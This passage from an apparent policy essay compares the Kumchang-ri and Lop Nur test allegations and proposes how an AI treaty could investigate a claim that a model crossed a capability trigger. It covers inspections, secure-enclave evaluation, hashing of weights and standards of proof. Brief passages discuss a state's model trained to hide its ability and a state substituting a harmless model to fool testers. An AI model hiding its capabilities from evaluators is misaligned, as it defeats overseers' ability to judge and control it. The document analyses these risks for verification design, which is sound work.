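Under a 1994 deal called the Agreed Framework, North Korea stopped its plutonium reactors at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. By the summer of 1998, American satellites had photographed thousands of workers digging into a mountain at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometres from Yongbyon. Some intelligence analysts thought North Korea was building a reactor or a plutonium extraction plant there, either of which would have broken the deal. Newspapers reported the suspicion in August. Two weeks later North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan, and Congress soon made part of the fuel oil money conditional on progress in resolving concerns about the site.

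A large tunnel was weak evidence by itself, because North Korea puts many ordinary military facilities underground. In November the chief American negotiator, Charles Kartman, told reporters there was compelling evidence of a nuclear purpose. American officials then clarified that the evidence was not conclusive.

The Agreed Framework gave the United States no right to enter Kumchang-ri, so Washington had to bargain for access. North Korea denied the charge and asked for $300 million for a visit, but Washington refused to pay cash. In March 1999 North Korea agreed to more than one visit, and the United States promised a step towards better relations. The United States then gave about 100,000 tons of food as part of a project to help North Korea grow more potatoes. American officials denied that the food was a payment for access, but few observers thought the two were unconnected.

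The American team visited in May 1999 and found a large, unfinished and empty set of tunnels. The State Department reported in June that the site contained no reactor or plutonium extraction plant, either complete or under construction. The tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a plutonium reactor. North Korea could have fitted an extraction plant into them with substantial changes, and the department could not rule out that North Korea had once intended some other nuclear use for them. A second team visited in May 2000 and found nothing that changed these conclusions.

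North Korea had nine months between the first newspaper reports and the first visit, long enough to remove equipment. Changing the shape of the tunnels without satellites noticing would have been much harder, so the finding about the reactor is convincing. The visits did not establish what the tunnels were for, and they could not rule out secret nuclear work elsewhere in the country. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, which is another route to a bomb. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall full of centrifuges at Yongbyon.

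The suspicion about a reactor at Kumchang-ri was probably a sincere mistake, which Kartman briefly exaggerated. The visits kept the mistake from ending the Agreed Framework, which lasted until the dispute over enrichment. But a state that receives food for opening an empty tunnel has a reason to look suspicious again.

### The allegation about Lop Nur

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. The next day Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosions, including one on 22 June 2020. He said that China had hidden its tests by "decoupling", which weakens the seismic waves from an underground blast (*Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026).

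DiNanno also said that China had been preparing tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons", meaning explosions as powerful as hundreds of tons of TNT. He gave no yield for the 2020 test, but Zhang (2026), in *Washington accusations condemned by Beijing*, combined the two claims and reported that DiNanno had put that test's yield in the hundreds of tons.

The accusation went further than earlier American statements. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), the State Department wrote in 2019 that China had "probably" carried out nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018, but did not conclude that China had broken the test-ban treaty.

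Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said on 17 February that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75, which he placed at Lop Nur, about 450 miles (720 kilometres) away. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as seeing "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". Six days later in Geneva, he called it a "probable explosion", according to Newsday. That is a weaker claim, and both are weaker than DiNanno's flat statement that China had conducted a nuclear test.

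Seismic waves can help distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, but they cannot show whether a small explosion was nuclear or chemical. To determine that, investigators would normally want radioactive traces. Osugi (2026) points out in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* that nobody had announced finding any. Yeaw would not tell NPR whether the United States had other intelligence.

### What the monitors reported

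The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of stations to detect nuclear explosions, including the one in Kazakhstan, which ThePrint identifies as PS23. On the day of DiNanno's speech, the CTBTO (2026) stated that its network had found no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" at the time of the alleged test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. It also said the network can detect blasts of about 500 tonnes or more.

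On 17 February, the day Yeaw described his evidence, the CTBTO (2026) reported that the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart". Both were "far below" the 500-tonne level, and the organization could not establish their cause "with confidence" from its recordings alone.

The statements are compatible, because a network can record a tremor without detecting the characteristics of a nuclear test. But Osugi found it unclear why the organization had waited to mention the two events, and the delay helped spread a misreading. On 11 February a Chinese ambassador, Li Song, said the first statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Batool writes in *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* that the organization "publicly rejected the claim".

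The organization reported that it had found no sign of a test, gave the size below which it might miss one, and later said it could not tell what had caused the two tremors. It did not reject or refute the claim. Osugi notes that the treaty leaves the final judgement on any event to the member states, not the organization.

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, examined the signal independently. It found that the compressional waves, which push and pull the ground along their direction of travel, were strong relative to the shear waves, which shake it from side to side. Explosions often produce this pattern because they push outwards in every direction, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. But small earthquakes can look similar, especially when recorded at a single station. Liang quotes NORSAR's conclusion that it "cannot confirm or refute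 the allegation".

Satellite photographs did not settle the question either. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, compared pictures of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. But they accept that China could have tested elsewhere on the large site, or in one of these tunnels without leaving signs visible from above.

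### How a cavity hides an explosion

When a bomb goes off in a tightly packed hole, it crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it pushes on the walls. The pressure is then low enough for the rock to spring back instead of breaking, and much weaker waves travel outwards. The explosion looks smaller to a distant station:

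apparent yield = true yield / decoupling factor

The largest decoupling factor on record is 70, in a salt dome, and the factor for other rock is 20 to 40, according to a 2012 report from the US National Academies of Sciences that Liang cites. Rodgers and Bermudez think Lop Nur suits decoupling because it is in a salt lake, but Liang notes that China's known tests there were in granite or other rock.

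Seismologists often estimate the yield of an ordinary explosion in hard rock with this formula:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tonnes of TNT. NORSAR's estimate was 3 to 15 tonnes, according to Osugi, although its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR the yield might be tens of tons. The table uses NORSAR's range to show how much a cavity could change the estimate.

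| Place of explosion | Factor | True yield behind a signal of 3–15 tonnes | True yield that would look like 500 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed into solid rock | 1 | 3–15 tonnes | 500 tonnes |
| Cavity in rock | 20–40 | 60–600 tonnes | 10,000–20,000 tonnes |
| Cavity in salt | 70 | 210–1,050 tonnes | 35,000 tonnes |

The last column is a theoretical upper limit. The volume of the cavity has to grow in proportion to the yield, and the American Sterling test, which produced the factor of 70, had a yield of only 380 tons. A country that wanted to hide a much larger test would have to dig out and dispose of a huge amount of rock without satellites detecting it. It also could not be sure beforehand how well the cavity would work.

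SWP's *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis by a German research institute, multiplies an estimate of 10 tons by 20 to 40 to get a true yield of 200 to 400 tons. It then argues that a yield this large strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because permitted chemical experiments are weaker. But the yield is that large only if China muffled the blast in a cavity, which is part of what the argument is supposed to prove. Without a cavity, the same signal could come from about 10 tons of ordinary explosive, or from an earthquake. Kaufmann counted circular arguments like this among the signs of threat inflation.

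SWP also suggests that the first tremor was the explosion and the second was the cavity collapsing. Stone, in *Can it Be An Earthquake?*, agrees that a collapse can cause paired tremors, but adds that earthquakes can too. The positions the CTBTO published are about 59 kilometres apart, which fits the collapse theory badly. Weak signals give poor locations, so the distance does not rule out a collapse. But Osugi puts the published positions more than 100 kilometres from the test site, which makes it hard to place both events beneath the site, as SWP does.

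### When silence is evidence

Suppose a third country thinks it equally likely that China did or did not test on a particular day. If the alleged test was a 1,000-tonne explosion in solid rock, the network might have only a 5 per cent chance of missing it. A report that the network found nothing would then lower the probability of a test from 50 to about 5 per cent. If a cavity made the blast look like 10 tonnes, the network might have a 95 per cent chance of failing to identify it, and the same report would lower the probability only to 49 per cent.

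These percentages are invented, but they show why a monitor's failure to detect a test is evidence only against tests above its detection limit. The CTBTO's first statement was good evidence against a large, undisguised test, which the United States had not alleged, but it had almost no bearing on a small, muffled one. The monitor's remote data can neither confirm nor refute an alleged test below the limit, and the same would be true of satellite data on an alleged data centre too small for satellites to detect.

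A faint seismic signal from western China is limited evidence of a secret test, because earthquakes are common there. Suppose the region has 20 small earthquakes for every secret test, and that 10 per cent of the earthquakes and 90 per cent of the tests look like explosions at a single station. Two earthquakes would then look like explosions for every 0.9 tests that did, so only about 31 per cent of the explosion-like signals would come from tests.

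The detection limit also varies by location. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform*, explains that analysts can find weaker events by comparing new recordings with older ones, and that this technique has improved since 2020. At a known test site, recordings of past explosions might let the network detect blasts of a few tons, according to a 2020 report that Liang cites. However, Kitov says the network's usual limit is still too high to detect a weapon-sized explosion in a cavity. Detecting an event is also easier than establishing what caused it. The ten Chinese tests between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), so even the smallest shook the ground more than 100 times as strongly as the 2020 event.

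### Why inspectors could not go

The test-ban treaty provides for inspections at the site of a suspected explosion, but it is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, partly because senators doubted that anyone could verify Chinese and Russian compliance. The United States therefore cannot use the treaty's inspections, which might have tested its accusation.

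If the treaty were in force, Washington could ask China for an explanation and then request an inspection, but it could face penalties if the request proved abusive. At least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council would have to approve the inspection. Inspectors could then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 kilometres across. The two positions the CTBTO published would not both fit inside one such area.

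The delay would also have made an inspection less likely to find evidence. One of the best signs of a recent underground nuclear explosion is argon-37, a radioactive gas that seeps up through the ground. Half of it decays every 35 days, so none would have been left by February 2026, more than five and a half years after the alleged test. Inspectors could still have drilled for longer-lasting debris, but they would have needed to know where to drill.

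The two governments could agree on a visit without the treaty, as the United States and North Korea did, but they have not agreed on even smaller steps. Yeaw said China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows them to its own site in Nevada. The Biden administration invited observers from the other four main nuclear powers to Nevada, but SWP reports that China and Russia declined.

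### What each side said the other gained

American officials argued that China could learn from secret tests. Yeaw said that countries do not take such risks "without an expectation of significant gain". China has announced only 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, so its scientists would learn more from each new one. The National Academies report said tests of 100 to 1,000 tons could help a country improve its weapon designs. Rodgers and Bermudez add that China might have been checking a weapon's safety, or that a permitted experiment might have released more energy than its designers intended.

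Beijing said that Washington wanted an excuse to resume its own testing. In October 2025 President Trump had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno made the accusation while explaining that phrase. According to SWP, the American testing moratorium also has a clause that lets the United States resume if another state tests. The accusation is therefore useful to Washington whether or not it is true. A state could similarly excuse its own breach of an AI agreement by claiming that a rival had crossed a capability trigger.

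The evidence for this motive is mixed. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the new American tests would not include nuclear explosions, and SWP argues that the United States would lose the most if everyone started testing again. But Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the Associated Press that some American weapons scientists want to resume testing whatever other countries do. Batool suggests that Washington also hoped to draw China into arms control talks, and DiNanno did call for a new treaty in the same speech.

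Eleven days after DiNanno's accusation, no other government had confirmed it, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026). In April 2026 the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said his organization was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes, Rudaw reported. In August SWP still called the evidence inconclusive, but argued that continued Chinese secrecy would be strong grounds for concluding that the test had happened. This overstates the value of secrecy as evidence, since an innocent nuclear power also has reasons to keep foreigners away from its test site.

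On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of decoupled blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Rodgers and Bermudez had suggested that similar experiments between 2021 and 2023 might explain why Washington became more certain about the 2020 event. If so, the United States could strengthen its case by publishing its comparison of those experiments with the 2020 event for other seismologists to check.

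## How an AI regime could test a contested allegation

The United States and China had no agreed way to settle the dispute over Lop Nur, so each could choose which evidence to discuss. A treaty with a capability trigger could set a procedure before anyone knew whom it would help. The accuser would submit a written charge and its evidence, and the accused state would reply. Investigators would then check what they could remotely, visit the site, test the model and issue a finding. Nobody has run such a procedure for an AI system, although most of its steps have precedents in arms control.

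The test of the model has the weakest precedent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. AI has no equivalent measurements. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence that all their colleagues would accept, so a regime would have to judge Heron mainly by what it does in a test.

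### Putting the accusation in writing

Country A would have to make separate claims about Heron's existence, ownership, capability and the date it crossed the trigger. For each claim, it would state its confidence and what evidence would prove the claim wrong. None of this needs new technology. Investigators could then report, for example, that two claims hold and two do not, instead of giving one verdict on the whole accusation.

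The accuser can spoil this step by changing its claim. If Heron fails the test, Country A could say it meant a later version. The treaty could treat any such change as a new allegation that needs its own evidence. But if the allegation is worded very narrowly, the accused state could rename Heron or alter its weights slightly and present the result as a different model. The allegation should therefore cover any model derived from the one it describes, and give details such as the model's location, approximate size and the test it passed.

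### The problem of secret evidence

Other states could test the claim only if they saw the engineer's log, but publishing it would endanger its source. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, the United States published its intelligence on Soviet missiles and gained much political support. But in a memorandum the following March, the CIA complained that the Soviets now knew "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In 1978, American officials had clear signs that Pakistan had misled them about a secret nuclear weapons programme. They kept the information to themselves, even though they recognised that publishing it would help other countries act.

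Governments often try to escape the dilemma by publishing a conclusion without the details behind it. Carnegie and Carson think this seldom works, because others need the details to check the claim, and the government making it usually has an interest in the outcome. The IAEA could expose the Niger documents as forgeries because it had the documents themselves, with wrong dates and titles that a one-line summary of the supposed uranium deal would have left out.

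| How Country A handles the log | Risk to the engineer | What others can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes it | High | The whole log | Country A may lose its source |
| Publishes only its conclusion | Low | Almost nothing | Others must trust Country A |
| Shows it to close allies | Fairly low | Allies can study the log | Other council members remain unconvinced |
| Gives it to the treaty body in confidence | Moderate | The body's experts can study it and report | Leaks, and evidence from one side only |
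| Uses it only to tell inspectors where to look | Fairly low | Whatever the inspectors find | The visit may itself point to the engineer |

Carnegie and Carson favour confidential review by an international organisation. The organisation needs secure storage, technical experts and a reputation for fairness. Its staff compare the secret material with other sources and publish their conclusions without the sensitive parts. Officials told Carnegie and Carson that leaks were rare, although one admitted that members of his organisation expected that a few states could spy on some of its systems.

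*The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) draws its statistical evidence from nuclear inspections. According to a summary of the article, governments shared more intelligence with the IAEA after it became better at protecting secrets, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing supports the article's argument fairly directly, but the fall in undeclared facilities is harder to attribute to confidentiality. This is because the end of the Cold War made the IAEA's reforms possible and also changed many countries' security in other ways.

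An accuser can still select its evidence under confidential review. Carnegie and Carson expect states to share evidence that incriminates their rivals and withhold evidence that incriminates themselves or their friends, and an organisation usually cannot tell what they have withheld. Country A could hand over the log of one successful run and withhold the records of failed runs. The treaty could require a signed statement that the accuser has disclosed any evidence against its own case. A dishonest government might sign anyway, but its officials would then have to lie to the treaty body instead of staying silent. The body could also appoint someone to argue Country B's side, since Country B cannot answer evidence it is not allowed to see.

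Outsiders can check the most when inspectors use the log only as a tip, because the published finding is then based on what the inspectors discovered themselves. But if inspectors go straight to one server room, Country B will ask who knew about it. Inspectors could disguise the tip by visiting other sites too, although with three decoys for every real visit, an allowance of 20 inspections a year would cover only five real leads.

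An insider could also go to the treaty body. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues offers whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe travel, and lets whistleblowers report anonymously. It protects people who report in good faith, which should include those who turn out to be mistaken. But Curveball was also an asylum seeker, and investigators cannot question an anonymous source. The treaty body could make asylum conditional on a full interview, which German intelligence refused to let the Americans conduct with Curveball.

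### The reply and checks from a distance

Under the same draft, the accused state must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, compared with the ten days the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for clarification. A useful reply would answer each claim separately. If Country B admits that Heron exists and belongs to the ministry, investigators can concentrate on what Heron can do.

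Country B could also send the treaty body a hash of Heron's weights, a short code calculated from the file, with its acknowledgement. Changing a single number in the weights would almost certainly produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the model from the hash. Country B might still register the wrong model, but it could not secretly weaken the registered one after learning what inspectors planned to test. Any laboratory could produce such a hash today. An accused state can undermine the reply more simply by deleting its logs or sending investigators masses of irrelevant documents, so the duty to preserve records should begin as soon as the notice arrives.

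Investigators can meanwhile use satellite pictures, electricity data and chip purchases to judge the size of the ministry's AI project, but not what Heron can do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds financial records that reveal chip rentals or hiring, and interviews with researchers and people close to them. The treaty body would need its own satellite pictures, since Country A might supply only the ones that look suspicious.

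Small sites are a further difficulty. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses a figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents for the size of data centre that outsiders can detect. The figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. If each H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, as in the calculation for the draft treaty's limits, 10,000 of them perform 10¹⁹. The time they would need to reach the upper limit on training is:

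10²⁴ / 10¹⁹ = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

A site slightly below the detectable size could therefore break the limit in little more than a day. Using a finished model would take far fewer chips.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest looking for the effects of a powerful model, because a state that has one will probably use it. They think outsiders could notice some economic and military uses, but might miss AI research and cyber operations. The electricity trigger concerns a cyber ability, so this method would be least helpful in a case like Heron's.

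### Getting into the building

Inspectors could visit data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest kind of audit would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests on samples of hardware, and monitoring designed to catch active deception, but the researchers who described it thought it was not yet feasible.

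A host government will worry about what else inspectors might learn. Harack and colleagues cite research finding that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors because he feared they would expose the security system that protected him. A government can therefore refuse an inspection for reasons other than hiding weapons. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. The judge could limit a warrant to particular rooms and records, which would make it harder for Country A to use an accusation as cover for spying. Scher and Thiergart also recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets.

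The accused state has an easier way to spoil the visit. Scher and colleagues would require it to open the site within 24 hours of the council's call. Until then, officials from another member could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. This would work well for missiles or racks of chips, but a model can leave through a cable. If Heron consists of a trillion numbers stored at one byte each, it fills one terabyte, and a connection of ten gigabits a second could carry it away in about 13 minutes:

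8 × 10¹² bits / 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

Inspectors would have to monitor or cut the site's network connections as soon as they announced the visit. Even then, Country B might have stored a copy of the model elsewhere months earlier. A visit is more useful for collecting logs, counting chips and interviewing staff than for finding a model that its owner wants to hide.

The regime would also need inspectors who understand what they find. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) puts the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If the treaty body borrowed experts from those companies instead of hiring its own, the inspectors might work for the accused developer's competitors.

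### Testing a model without giving it away

Country B will not want to give foreigners Heron's weights. The testers will want to keep the test secret from Country B beforehand, because its engineers could train Heron to fail it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) makes this argument for keeping test content secret.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, report a trial that protected both secrets. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google model whose weights are not public, on private safety questions from MLCommons, an AI testing consortium, and on others from Singapore's AI safety institute. They used a secure enclave, which is a protected part of a computer where the hardware encrypts everything in memory, so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. The method works as follows:

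1. One party starts an enclave running software that both parties can examine.
2. The chip signs a hash of that software, and each party checks that it matches the version it agreed to.
3. The developer sends in the weights and the testers send in their questions, both encrypted.
4. The enclave runs code only after both parties approve it. Either party may hide sensitive lines, but the hidden code can use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
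5. The testers receive the overall scores, and the enclave shuts down.

The chip manufacturer and the company operating the computers would have to collude to break these protections. Google owned the model and operated the computers in the trial, so the testers depended on the chip manufacturers being independent of Google. In a dispute between the United States and China, Beijing would have to trust an Nvidia processor and a signature that relies on Intel or AMD. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that Nvidia had not designed its version of this technology to resist advanced physical attacks. They thought it might take several years to obtain secure chips if existing ones had unfixable flaws.

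The trial was also simpler than a test of Heron would be, because Gemini answered questions, while Heron would have to use tools to work through a network of forty computers. Overall scores would not show whether Heron had cheated or had help from an engineer, so someone both sides trust would need to read the full record inside the enclave. Whoever starts the enclave can also switch it off. Country B should not have that power, since it could end the test as soon as Heron began to do well.

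Testing the model in a guarded building would require less new technology, and governments could attempt it with existing equipment. Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre that both sides trust, and Harack and colleagues include one in their plan for verifying an AI treaty. It might be in a third country, with no connection to the outside. Both governments would examine the computers. Country B would bring an encrypted copy of Heron, and its engineers would watch the test and then watch inspectors destroy the drives. Each side would still worry that the other had bribed the guards or hidden a transmitter in the hardware.

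The two governments should settle the test rules, such as the harness and the treatment of cheating, when they sign the treaty. Only the details of the test network should stay secret. If Country A designed the network alone, it could make the network unusually easy to attack. Instead, each side could submit twenty networks of agreed difficulty, and the treaty body would pick several at random. The treaty body could also test models whose abilities it already knew, to find out how often the procedure gives the wrong answer.

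Inspectors must then confirm they have the right model. They can compare its hash with the one Country B registered and with hashes in the ministry's own records. Scher and Thiergart also propose repeating part of the training to see whether it produces the same weights, and keeping secure records that show whether one model is a slightly altered version of another. In 2024 the two thought reliable hash matching of models was one to four years away. If the engineer's log includes Heron's inputs and outputs, the treaty body could give the same inputs to the model it received. Very different outputs would suggest either that Country B had handed over another model or that the log was forged, and inspectors would need other evidence to decide which.

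Even if testers have the right model, it may have been trained to hide its ability. They could try to recover that ability with further training, but this would require much more access to the weights than asking the model questions does. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that testers have drawn out the full ability of a sufficiently advanced model.

### What a test result would change

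Before any investigation, Country A's accusation had raised to 25 per cent the third country's estimate of the chance that Heron had crossed the trigger. Suppose the test flags 80 per cent of models that have crossed and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those that have not. In 400 cases like this one, 100 models have crossed and 300 have not. The test flags 80 of the models that have crossed and 15 of those that have not, so the chance that a flagged model has crossed is 80 in 95, or 84 per cent. It clears 20 models that have crossed and 285 that have not, so there is still about a 7 per cent chance that a cleared model has crossed.

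These rates hold only if inspectors have the right model. If a guilty state hands over a harmless substitute half the time, the test catches only 42.5 per cent of crossings, because it flags substitutes no more often than any other harmless model.

| | Chance of a crossing if the test flags the model | Chance of a crossing if the test clears it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors always get the right model | 84% | 7% |
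| A guilty state substitutes another model half the time | 74% | 17% |

If Country B is innocent, it has a reason to welcome checks on the model's identity, because they make a favorable result more convincing.

Repeating the test can help too. If a second, independent test also flags Heron, the probability rises from 84 to 99 per cent. If the second test clears it, the probability falls to 53 per cent, which leaves the allegation unresolved. But the second test is independent only if it could avoid the first one's mistake. Running Heron ten more times with the same faulty network would mostly repeat the error, so another team should use different networks and, if the treaty permits, a second harness.

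### The accused cannot prove that no other model exists

Even a perfect test of Heron would provide no evidence about a model in another building. Harack and colleagues explain that a state can support claims about the sites, people and equipment it has declared, but has great difficulty showing that it has declared everything.

Accounting for Country B's known chips would leave fewer available for a secret project. But if even 1 per cent of a stock of 100,000 went unaccounted for, those 1,000 chips could run many copies of a finished model.

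The treaty could require states to register every model trained above a certain size. An unregistered model would then be a violation whatever it could do, so inspectors could confirm Country A's claim about another building by finding one there. Country B would not have to prove a negative. The treaty should avoid making that demand, as the Security Council did when it required Iraq to account for weapons it had destroyed without witnesses. If inspectors found nothing, they would report which sites and chips they had checked.

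### The procedure in the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues have proposed one of the most detailed procedures so far. Their proposal mainly limits compute, so a typical dispute would be about hidden chips or an oversized training run, which inspectors can measure. Its technical body could also test the models that members declare, but largely to decide whether to change the compute limits. The table sets out what Articles X to XII would mean for an accusation about capability.

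| Provision | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification within 5 days | Keeps the accused from stalling | Too short for a new model test |
| Access within 24 hours of the council's call | Leaves little time to move hardware | Leaves plenty of time to move a model |
| Executive council must approve inspections by consensus | Blocks frivolous requests | Lets a member block an inspection of itself |
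| Up to 20 inspections a year in each country | Limits harassment | Weak leads could use up the allowance |
| Force allowed on "credible evidence" | May deter violations | The council reviews the evidence after the attack |

The requirement for consensus is the most serious weakness, because the council would begin with only the United States and China as members and either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The accused state must also approve the inspectors. Removing the accused state's vote would not help while the council has two members, because the accuser would then decide alone. The test-ban treaty avoids this problem by letting a majority of its much larger council approve an inspection. An AI treaty could use a similar council, or give the decision to the kind of judge that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests.

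The draft also handles secret evidence badly. Its technical body must protect state secrets and whistleblowers' identities, but it must also give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. An American report on a Chinese laboratory would therefore reach Beijing, perhaps with enough detail to expose the source. Washington would probably withhold such a report, as Carnegie and Carson would predict.

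The draft lets a state take forcible measures, such as bombing a laboratory, without anyone's approval, although inspecting the laboratory would require the council's unanimous approval. The draft calls these measures "Protective Actions". A state that takes one must publish the action's purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, but does not have to publish the evidence. The other members agree not to retaliate if the action meets the treaty's conditions.

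Scher and colleagues expect states to try sanctions before force except in an emergency, and they chose short deadlines hoping that governments would wait for a ruling. Governments would be more likely to wait if the accused state could not block the inspection the ruling depends on.

### Inspections without an accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University propose excluding the accuser from some cases. They studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two countries, the members inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international organisation 47 per cent of the time, and these inspectors were eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring.

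Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an AI organisation that would continuously collect data on electricity, chip exports and the use of cloud computing. Inspectors would visit sites routinely, at a member's request, or when the data looked unusual. A sufficiently strange pattern of computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. They argue that states seldom request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector, so a treaty should not depend on someone being willing to accuse the suspect.

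This would also avoid part of the disclosure problem, since no government would need to reveal a spy to start an inspection. But it is easier to imagine for a compute limit than for a capability trigger. If Heron improved because its engineers found a better way to prompt it, the ministry's electricity use might not change.

False alarms could also overwhelm the inspectors. If the system monitored 1,000 data centres and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them each month, it would trigger 120 needless inspections a year. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more violations, and a state that knew the threshold could spread its computing across several sites to stay below it. A rival might also tamper with the data to provoke an inspection. The proposal came out of a two-day research event in April 2026 and leaves the choice of thresholds to later work. Automatic triggers look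 worthwhile for finding unexplained computing, but states would still need a way to raise allegations about what a particular model can do.

### How much proof for which response

A regime should demand more proof for a response that does more harm when it is wrong. The cautious analyst's calculation can set the standard for each response. If *W* is the harm from acting against an innocent state, and *M* the harm from failing to act against a guilty one, acting is the better choice when the probability of a crossing is above:

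*W* / (*W* + *M*)

For example, if a mistaken halt does four times as much harm as delaying a justified one, the threshold is 80 per cent. The ratios below are invented. Governments would disagree about the right ratio, but they could debate it while writing the treaty, before any of them had a particular rival to accuse.

| Response | *W* : *M* | Confidence needed | Can the regime undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
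| Inspection and model test | 1 : 9 | 10% | Mostly, though secrets may escape |
| Two-week freeze | 1 : 4 | 20% | Yes, apart from the lost time |
| Conditional halt | 4 : 1 | 80% | Partly, since a long delay is hard to make up |
| Attack on a data centre | 19 : 1 | 95% | No |

On these figures, the accusation against Heron has a 25 per cent chance of being true, which would justify a test and a short freeze. A positive test would raise that to 84 per cent, enough to justify the halt but not an attack. An investigating body could not calculate an exact probability, so in practice it would probably state its confidence in words, as the OPCW's team did with "reasonable grounds". It should still define a different standard for each response. The draft agreement uses "credible information" for inspections and "credible evidence" for force, two terms that are hard to tell apart.

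During a freeze, Country B would give the treaty body a sealed copy of Heron and stop using the model or training a successor. The freeze would end automatically after two weeks unless investigators had found enough evidence to justify extending it. The regime could require Country A to pause its most advanced training for the same period, so that a false accusation would not widen its lead.

The treaty body also needs to be able to return a verdict of "unresolved". If it can only convict or acquit, it will have to treat a 53 per cent probability as a certainty, and a true accusation with too little evidence will look like a lie. An unresolved verdict should set out which claims investigators confirmed, which they could not test, and what further evidence would settle the matter. It should record separately whether the accused state refused access. Russia's campaign about the Ukrainian laboratories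 shows how an accuser can exploit an open question. A detailed verdict would not stop that, but it would help other governments see how little of the accusation investigators had confirmed.

This process may be too slow, since a full test may take weeks and a dangerous model could spread to other countries in an afternoon. The freeze is meant to cover that period, but it depends on Country B obeying it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so the tests would need constant revision. If the treaty body updated them only at a conference every few years, it might end up testing for an obsolete danger.

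A government that believes its survival is at stake may not wait for the test. If it thinks missing a crossing would be 99 times as bad as a mistaken attack, it would attack once it put the probability of a crossing just above 1 per cent. The probability would remain higher than that even after a test cleared the model, so no standard of proof could restrain such a government. Most allegations would probably be less extreme. Two weeks is a small part of the six to nine months by which American companies say they lead Chinese ones, so a state with that kind of lead could usually wait safely for the test. Waiting would be harder to justify if AI systems began to improve their successors so quickly that two weeks decided who was ahead. For that situation, the treaty could let a few council members impose a freeze within hours, on weaker evidence than usual. The freeze would lapse after a few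 days unless the full council approved it.

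## Penalties for abusive accusations

If a state can start an inspection or a freeze on fairly weak evidence, it can also accuse a rival falsely with little risk to itself. The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues sets no penalty specifically for false accusations. Two arms control treaties address abusive inspection requests, in quite different ways.

### What the two treaties provide

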